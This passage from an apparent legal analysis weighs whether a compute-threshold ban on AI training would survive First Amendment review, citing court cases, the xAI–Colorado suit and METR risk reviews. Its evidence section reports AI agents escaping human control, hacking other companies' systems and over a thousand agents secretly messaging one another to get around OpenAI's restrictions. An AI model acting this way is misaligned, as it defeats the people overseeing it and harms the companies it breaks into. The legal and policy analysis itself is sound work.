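Exempting **models that cannot converse** would probably do the most damage to the argument that the ban is unrelated to the suppression of ideas, even though this exemption may look the most sensible because it would spare weather forecasting and other scientific work. The ban would then cover only models that can communicate with people. That is close to what the U.S. Supreme Court warned against in *Johnson*, where it said that the government may not single out conduct for its "communicative nature." The exemption would also strengthen the comparison with Minnesota's tax on ink and paper.

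The government could answer that general ability makes a model dangerous, and that conversation is only a rough sign of that ability. In that case, it would do better to exempt models that cannot operate other software. That exemption would match the fear of autonomous action much more closely, although officials would have to test what each model can do.

A developer who successfully challenged an exemption might not gain much. In 1991, Congress banned most automated calls to cell phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls sued. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional because it favored one kind of message. But the Court struck down only the exemption, so the consultants still could not make their calls. If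 a court treated a compute-threshold ban the same way, a successful challenge to the medical exemption would only extend the ban to medical models.

### xAI's case against Colorado

xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's SB 24-205, filed on April 9, 2026, is an example of a challenge to a state law that does regulate what AI systems produce. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Penalties were up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

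In its complaint, xAI accuses Colorado of both silencing and compelling speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems." Chambers and Partners' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* quotes xAI as saying it would have to make different choices about training data and responses to prompts "in order to generate Colorado's preferred expressive outputs."

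Colorado could reply that discrimination in hiring is conduct, even when a computer program is involved. But xAI could at least point to outputs it would have to change, which a developer challenging the sample statute could not do. xAI's suit over Minnesota's "nudification" ban is also about outputs, and AI Challenge Watch lists it as a challenge to a content-based restriction.

In its complaint against Colorado, xAI claims that developing an AI model is itself an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If a court agreed, developers could more easily get First Amendment review of a compute limit on training. They would still have to show that the government's reason for the limit was related to expression.

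No court has ruled on that claim. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its complaint is based on the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees equal treatment under the law, and not on free speech, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement in late April at both sides' request.

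Colorado then replaced the law on May 14 with a version due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new version concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the change removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could make some or all of the company's claims moot.

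The case was still open in October 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended. LawFuel says that the pause also covers the new law, and that it will last until 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file within 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules. The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26, for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted comments (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If xAI renews its challenge, it will be attacking a law that has much less to do with its models' output, so the court may never need to decide whether developing a model is expressive.

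## Is the government's interest substantial, and how much proof is needed?

Even if a court accepts that a compute limit is unrelated to suppressing ideas, the government must still show that Congress had the power to enact it and that it serves an important interest. Congress's power should be easier to show. Few judges would deny that preventing mass deaths or an attack on the power grid is important, so the argument would mostly be about proof. The government would need evidence that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it.

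### Congress's power to enact the ban

The commerce power almost certainly covers large training runs, but it has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun near a school because gun possession is not an economic activity, whereas training a commercial model clearly is. The government's hardest case would be a university that trained a huge model for pure research and never released it. Even then, *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a case about homegrown marijuana, would help the government because it let Congress regulate noncommercial activity when exempting it would undermine a wider set of rules.

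A treaty could give Congress a second source of power. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want the United States to seek international agreements against AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. Lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law that was not based on a treaty.

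However, a treaty would not excuse Congress from the First Amendment. In *Boos v. Barry*, a case about signs near embassies, the Supreme Court repeated that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. A treaty capping compute would establish that Congress has the power to enact a ban, which the government could probably show anyway, but the ban would still have to pass the rest of the O'Brien test.

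### What the cable television cases require

The main precedents on proof come from a dispute over cable television. In 1992, Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and larger systems had to set aside a third of their channels for these stations. Most cable companies had a local monopoly and competed with broadcasters for advertising. Congress feared that they would drop many stations, which would then decline or fail, leaving less to watch for the 40 percent of households without cable. The cable companies sued because the rules took away channels they wanted to fill themselves.

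The Supreme Court first ruled on the rules in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), often called *Turner I*. It treated them as content-neutral, applied the O'Brien test and agreed that preserving free local television was important. But four justices said an interest's importance in the abstract doesn't show that the law advances it. They wanted the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural," and that the rules would relieve them "in a direct and material way." The Court sent the case back to the trial court.

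The two sides then spent 18 months collecting evidence, adding to the three years of hearings that Congress had held before passing the law. The record ran to tens of thousands of pages. In *Turner II* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four.

Much of the harm had already begun. In 1989, the typical cable system left out about 11 percent of local stations. By 1992, according to one of the cable companies' own experts, the figure was between 19 and 31 percent. Cable companies had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year, and some stations had gone bankrupt.

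The cable companies also had good evidence. During the years without carriage rules, only 31 stations went off the air, while 263 new ones started. The Supreme Court acknowledged that this could support the opposite conclusion to the one Congress reached. But the Court only had to decide whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether Congress was right. It added that Congress may act before "the entire harm occurs."

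Several other parts of the decision would help the government defend a compute limit. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997) that deference to Congress has "special significance" when an industry is going through rapid economic and technological change, a description that fits AI at least as well as cable. The justices also demanded less evidence from Congress than they would from a federal agency. They accepted testimony from broadcasters who stood to gain from the rules, so developers could not have a safety group's research rejected just because the group had campaigned for a ban.

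The decision also gives the ban's drafters a reason to word its findings carefully. In the second round of the case, the government argued that losing even a few stations would be critical, while the cable companies argued that only the collapse of the whole industry would count. The Supreme Court rejected both positions and held the parties to the goals Congress had written into the law. A finding in the sample statute that larger models "will probably end human civilization" would therefore require the government to prove far more than a finding that AI agents are likely to damage important computer networks.

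Listing several dangers might be safer than relying on one. Justice Stephen Breyer provided the fifth vote in 1997 because he thought the rules preserved local television, although he did not accept the argument about unfair competition.

The four dissenters, led by Justice O'Connor, agreed that Congress deserves deference. But they thought judges also have an "independent duty" to examine whether its conclusions are reasonable.

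A judge who leaned toward the Supreme Court dissenters' view would examine the evidence on AI more closely, especially since a total ban burdens developers far more than the cable rules burdened cable companies. Almost 95 percent of cable systems had not needed to drop any programming to comply with those rules.

### New fears need more evidence

The amount of proof needed also depends on how familiar the feared harm is. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), a political committee and a candidate challenged Missouri's limits on campaign contributions, arguing that the state had no evidence that larger gifts corrupted anyone. Missouri offered little beyond a state senator's affidavit, some newspaper reports and a ballot measure that voters had approved by a wide margin.

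The Supreme Court upheld Missouri's limits on campaign contributions. According to the Federal Election Commission's summary, *Nixon v. Shrink PAC*, the justices rejected the argument that Missouri had to produce concrete evidence of corruption, because the potential for large gifts to corrupt politicians was already well understood. But the Court added that the evidence a government needs will vary with the "novelty and plausibility" of its justification.

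*Shrink* was about campaign contributions, which have their own standard of review, so a court would not have to follow it in an O'Brien case. Developers would cite it anyway, because the risk that software could escape human control and cause a catastrophe is a very novel justification for a law. The government would do better to emphasize harms that judges already know, such as break-ins at hospital computer networks. Congress would not need to prove that these break-ins are dangerous, only that AI agents are likely to carry them out.

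### What the record would contain in late 2026

When they announced their bill in September 2026, its sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged cases in which their AI systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also described an incident at OpenAI, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

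Congress has better sources on this subject than a press release from a bill's sponsors, which is advocacy. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. With the September 30 hearing, titled "Rogue AI," Congress has started to build the kind of record that mattered in *Turner*.

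These incidents are good evidence that AI agents sometimes do things their developers have forbidden, but weaker evidence of catastrophe, since the sponsors did not claim that any of the incidents killed anyone.

METR's staff also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Developers would stress the words "plausibly" and "minimal," while the government would point out that the finding came from outsiders and covered four leading companies.

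The developers' best evidence is that independent reviewers have judged the current risk of catastrophe to be low. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's own assessment of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

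That review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale," which a government lawyer would certainly quote to defend a limit on scale.

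### Is AI progress speeding up?

If the risk is low because models aren't capable enough, it matters how quickly they are improving. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, reviewing data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

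Faster research isn't a harm in itself, and it could bring large benefits. It matters to a court because Congress might have less time to react if it waited for clearer signs of danger. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

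Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, that the trend is becoming harder to measure. Under *Turner*, this uncertainty would not defeat the government, because Congress may choose between reasonable readings of the evidence.

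### Can the companies' own warnings be used against them?

A developer that sued would have trouble calling the danger conjectural if its own executives had warned the public about it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In 2023, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also quotes an OpenAI pledge to "halt further development" if it could not operate its technology safely, and a 2023 Anthropic commitment to "pause the scaling" of new models or delay their release if the technology outpaced its safeguards.

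The companies might be exaggerating in these warnings, since calling a product dangerous can make it sound impressive. The warnings also support the government's interest better than they support the sample statute, because the companies' pledges to pause depend on whether their safeguards are adequate, not on how much compute they use.

The public may not have seen the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the material METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Brinsa describes a similar gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2," but said in the private version that it was plausible the speedup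 had exceeded that factor, although its central estimate was slightly lower.

Congress could demand the missing material. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A lawsuit might also reveal it. In the cable case, the evidence gathered after the first appeal included an industry memo telling local systems to make room for an affiliated channel: "if you don't have free channels . . . make one free." A developer that challenged a compute limit might have to hand over its internal risk assessments, which could discourage some companies from suing. But the redacted evidence might not all favor the government, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

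### Is a forecast about future models enough?

*Turner II* and *TikTok* both allow Congress to act on predictions. But in *Turner II*, stations were already losing their place on cable, and Congress predicted that more would. The catastrophe that supporters of a compute limit fear has not happened so far.

The government's best argument would combine METR's findings. If current models are safe mainly because they are weak, and they are quickly becoming stronger, the main reason to think they are safe will disappear unless safeguards improve as quickly. A judge could accept this argument without believing any particular story about robots or superintelligence, and its premises come from people who had unusual access to the evidence.

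Developers would answer that nothing in it shows when the risk becomes high or that 10^26 operations is close to the right limit, and they could add that safeguards might well improve. These are reasonable objections to the policy, but *Turner II* sets a lower standard of proof. Given the incidents of 2026, a prediction that more capable agents will cause serious cyberattacks would probably meet it. A prediction that AI will overthrow governments or kill most people is more doubtful, and a judge who took *Shrink* seriously might want much more evidence.

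The government might argue that the size of the harm makes up for its low probability. A 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths amounts to an average of 100,000 deaths, which is more than enough to justify most regulations. Four justices used similar reasoning in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a free-speech case in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. They adopted a formula that weighed "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the restriction on speech.

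The government would not be eager to rely on *Dennis*. The Supreme Court later adopted the much more protective "imminent lawless action" test for advocacy, partly because almost any restriction looks justified if the imagined disaster is large enough. The sample statute doesn't punish advocacy, so a court could still consider the size of the harm under O'Brien, but it would probably want some evidence for the 1 percent figure.

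### Would the ban actually help?

*Turner I* requires the government to prove the danger and to show that the ban would relieve it in a direct and material way. The government's evidence on the second point is less complete. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 ran on models that companies had already trained, and the sample statute would let companies keep using those models because it forbids only new training runs above the threshold. The incidents therefore help to prove the danger but are little evidence of how much the ban would reduce it.

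METR's assessment also creates a difficulty, because its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Developers could argue that a limit on compute would not address the real cause, since AI systems would keep helping researchers find better methods. The government could reply that compute could still matter a great deal to progress even if it doesn't explain why progress sped up, and that a ban would stop companies from training larger models to do the research. How well compute tracks danger also affects how well the ban fits its purpose.

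Foreign developers are another problem, because an American law would not stop a company in China from training a larger model. The ban might delay the most dangerous systems by only, say, a year before they appeared abroad. A court could still find that a year's delay is a material benefit. The government would have a stronger case if other countries had agreed to the same limit, so a treaty could be very useful as evidence that the ban would work, even if Congress did not need one for the power to enact it.

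### Restricting AI without a public record

The case would look very different if the government offered no evidence. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the administration gave no public explanation, and Anthropic responded by blocking access to both models for everyone, including Americans.

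If Anthropic had challenged the controls on free-speech grounds and the court had applied intermediate scrutiny, the government could not have relied on *Turner* in the usual way, because there were no hearings or findings about these models for the court to defer to. Its lawyers could have supplied a reason later, but in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), about a football coach who prayed on the field, the Court said that reasons for restricting First Amendment rights must be "genuine, not hypothesized." The government might have had good classified evidence, but in *TikTok* the Court declined to consider evidence that the challengers could not see.

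Anthropic's users would also have had a more concrete complaint than users under the sample statute, because they lost access to models they were already using. The Cato Institute worries that a single official can now "silence entire models" and wants Congress to restrict such powers.

The government would still have had some advantages. Courts usually defer heavily to the executive branch on national security, and federal law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge an agency's reasoning. That exemption doesn't block constitutional claims, so a free-speech suit might have been Anthropic's best way to force the administration to explain its decision.

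## Does a compute limit restrict more expression than it needs to?

Even if the government shows that frontier models are dangerous and that a compute limit would help, it could still lose under the last part of the O'Brien test, where the sample statute is most vulnerable. Under *Ward*, a law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though Congress doesn't have to choose the least restrictive law that would work. Developers would argue that training compute is a poor measure of danger, so the ban would stop harmless models and miss harmful ones. They would also argue that Congress had less restrictive tools and never seriously tried them.

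### How hard must Congress look for something milder?

*McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) is the developers' best precedent for arguing that the government could use less restrictive measures. Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, with exceptions for patients, staff and people passing by. Eleanor McCullen used to talk quietly with women outside a Boston clinic about alternatives to abortion, and the law kept her too far away to do so. The Supreme Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but all nine justices still voted to strike it down.

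Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the state had a legitimate interest in safe sidewalks and clear entrances. But Massachusetts already had a law against blocking a clinic's entrance, and it could not point to a single prosecution under such laws in at least 17 years. It could also have sought court orders against particular offenders. Most of the evidence of crowding came from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the challenged law covered clinics across the state. Roberts acknowledged that a painted line on a sidewalk is easy to enforce, but wrote that the government must show that milder measures would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier."

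A compute threshold has the same appeal as the painted line in *McCullen*, because it is fairly easy to tell which side a training run is on. Under that decision, this convenience would not be enough to justify the limit. Developers would also point to the 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs, which the government revoked in early 2025, before much could be learned about how well it worked. The government would answer that *McCullen* involved public sidewalks, where speech gets especially strong protection, rather than data centers.

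The Court demanded much less in *Paxton*. The pornography industry argued that other ways of protecting children would work better, and that children could still find sexual material on sites the Texas law didn't cover. The Court replied that intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to use the least restrictive means (FindLaw's copy of the decision).

The Texas law also uses a numerical threshold, requiring a commercial website to check visitors' ages only if more than one-third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. A site at 32% is exempt, even if a child could find the same video there as on a covered site at 34%. The Court upheld the law anyway, so the government could cite *Paxton* to show that a rough threshold can still be narrow enough.

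But adults in Texas could see everything on the covered sites once they proved their age. The Court also stressed that age checks are a traditional way to keep children from buying alcohol or sexual material. The sample statute has no such tradition to support it, and a developer cannot do anything comparable to showing a driver's license.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented in *Paxton*, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought the law burdened adults because of the content they wanted to see, so strict scrutiny should apply. She would have let the law stand if Texas proved that it had no way to protect children equally well while burdening adults less. Her argument doesn't directly cover the sample statute, which is content-neutral on its face, but it would matter a great deal if a court decided that Congress was really worried about what models tell people.

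Roberts wrote *McCullen* and joined the majority in *Paxton*, so he presumably saw no conflict. The size of the burden may explain the difference between the two cases. Massachusetts kept speakers off part of the sidewalk altogether, while Texas made adults prove their age. A complete ban on large training runs seems closer to the Massachusetts law. If so, the government would have to explain why milder tools would fail, although, judging by *TikTok*, a court might accept a fairly general explanation when national security is at stake.

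### How well does compute track danger?

Developers could quote supporters of compute thresholds on this point. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look. But they also called it a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm." They recommended using a threshold as an initial filter, so that a large training run would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would help decide what else the developer had to do. They said compute alone should generally not determine the final safety measures, but under the sample statute it does.

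Evidence since then has weakened the case for a 10^26 threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the training that follows the main run. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

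Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The sample statute would make it a crime to train Grok 4 again, but would let Anthropic keep training those Claude models, which are newer and probably more capable. If capability is what makes a model dangerous, the statute would probably ban a less dangerous model than the ones it allows.

Lawyers call a law over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. IT之家 reports an example of under-inclusion from McCandlish, who said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That incident is part of the government's evidence that AI agents are dangerous. If the models involved fell below the threshold, a developer could have trained them legally under the sample statute.

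Under-inclusion alone would probably not defeat the ban, since the Court allowed it in both *TikTok* and *Paxton*. But it could weaken the government's claim that the ban would materially reduce the danger.

Over-inclusion is the bigger legal problem under *Ward*, because part of the burden on speech achieves nothing. The known models above 10^26 are general-purpose, so the usual example, a huge model that only predicts the weather, is mostly hypothetical. Better examples are a large language model that writes and translates well but is bad at hacking, and a model like Grok 4, which people have already used without a catastrophe. The government would reply that nobody can know in advance which large models will be harmless. That seems true of a model that would be the most capable yet, but much less true of one that would only match an existing model.

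### How long would a threshold last?

Even a well-chosen threshold would become less accurate as training methods improve. Epoch AI uses the term "software efficiency" for reaching the same capability with less compute. Suppose that improvements divide the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *k* every year, and that the ability now takes 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. After *t* years, it takes:

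10^27 / k^t

This reaches 10^26 when k^t = 10, so the tenfold margin lasts:

t = 1 / log10(k) years

For k = 3, log10(k) is about 0.477, and the margin lasts about 2.1 years. After that, a developer could legally train a model with the ability the ban was meant to prevent.

| Yearly efficiency gain (k) | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 1.4 years |
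| 10 | 1 year |

Estimates of k, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, have commonly been about 3. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this compute requirement had halved roughly every eight months, which makes k about 2.8. Their range of 5 to 14 months puts k between 1.8 and 5.3.

A more recent experiment gives a lower number. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or k = 1.9.

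That experiment is a weak guide to frontier models. Its largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of what the sample statute allows, and it left out the training that follows pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text). Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique that saves only 10% at 10^20 operations makes training four times more efficient at 10^25. So efficiency near the threshold may have risen faster than Patel and Han's figure suggests. But for the same reason, a figure measured while runs were growing could overstate efficiency gains under a ban, which would stop runs from growing and unlocking further gains.

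There are also signs that progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied data from 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' errors in predicting text, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. These figures don't give a value for k, because larger runs and better methods both reduce errors. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, and he expects faster gains as AI systems do more of the research. If k reached 10, a tenfold margin would last a year.

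Congress could respond by lowering the threshold, but each cut would stop more harmless models as well as more dangerous ones. With k = 3, Congress would have to cut 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep the same protection. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, though for safety regulation, not a ban. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 known models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2024 and none had passed 10^26. A ban at 10^25 would therefore forbid anyone from repeating training runs that produced widely used models in 2023 and 2024.

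An early draft of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, tried to avoid this problem. It would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That definition would keep up with better algorithms, but a developer would have to predict a model's performance before training it, which is a lot to ask under a criminal law.

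### Ways to get more from less training

A developer could also try to get around the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos studied four techniques that could become loopholes in the American and European rules of the time. They want to close the loopholes, but warn that their estimates of how much compute the techniques save come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Would the sample statute count it? |
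|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Yes |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The new model's training, but perhaps not the old model's |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% less training compute | Probably, if both stages count |
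| More compute at use | Lets the model do more work on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | No |

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher." If a developer trained a student with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit, and got the full tenfold saving, the student could match a model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^26. The teacher could be a model trained above the threshold before Congress enacted the ban, because the sample statute forbids training such models but not using them.

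The last technique in the table would be the hardest to block. A company could take a model small enough to be legal and run it for hours on one problem. Congress could limit that too, but doing so would restrict how people use models they already have, which would burden far more speech than a limit on new training runs.

A compute limit would still have some use despite these techniques. A company that spent 1,000 times more on every answer could afford to run far fewer copies of the model. Heim and Koessler note that, for a given training method, a developer who cuts compute usually ends up with a less capable model. The ban would probably slow some dangerous work, and under the lenient *Albertini* formula that could be enough. But these techniques make the ban's effect on harmless models harder to justify, since a determined developer might reach much of the dangerous ability anyway.

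### Disclosure, testing, licensing and liability

A court that took *McCullen* seriously would expect the government to explain why it rejected the obvious alternatives.

**Disclosure** would be the mildest alternative to a compute limit. Developers would report large training runs, their test results and any serious incidents, and every run could go ahead. This would help officials notice a problem, but it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model it had reported. The government could probably persuade a judge that disclosure is not enough for the worst dangers. Its case would be stronger if it had required disclosure for a few years and could show what went wrong.

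Congress could instead let developers train models of any size but require each model to pass tests before release. The government's best objection is that the danger may begin earlier. METR's finding about possible "rogue deployments" concerned agents inside AI companies, and a thief could steal a model's weights before release. Congress could partly answer this objection by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a similar rule, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. But a waiting period would not prevent theft, and a test is useful only if it can detect the danger.

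Licensing seems to be the developers' best alternative because it acts before training starts. Congress could forbid runs above 10^26 operations unless the developer had strong security, had tested smaller versions of the model and had a plan for stopping the run. The compute threshold would then determine who must undergo closer examination, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Harmless projects could go ahead, but the licensing procedure would be important because of the prior-restraint problem.

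The government could reply that nobody yet knows which precautions make a very large model safe, so officials would have no sound basis for granting a license. That might be right for models far beyond today's, but it is a weak reason to refuse a license to train a model comparable to Grok 4.

**Liability** would make developers pay for the harm their models cause. A company that expects to pay for ordinary accidents has a reason to prevent them, but liability works badly for a catastrophe. American agencies often value a life at around $10 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, which no AI developer could pay. A judge would probably accept that Congress need not rely on lawsuits after such a disaster.

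A law could also combine these measures by requiring disclosure from every large developer, licenses for the largest runs and insurance for the remaining risk. The government would then have to explain why the combination would fail, not just why each measure would fail alone.

### Limits based on what a model can do

If ability is the real concern, Congress could try to limit ability directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The usual calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

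loss = − average of ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one-quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

Pachocki suggested that developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want companies to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. This would be an agreement between companies, but Congress could copy it. Developers could then cite a limit that the industry had proposed and that, unlike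 the sample statute, would loosen as safeguards improved.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

A model's loss doesn't reflect what it learns after pretraining, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, yet Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A loss limit between those values would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

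Kaplan also objects that a developer could, with almost no effort, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report. A limit on pretraining could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

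Other writers had found similar problems with perplexity limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight models (those whose weights are public) with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half.

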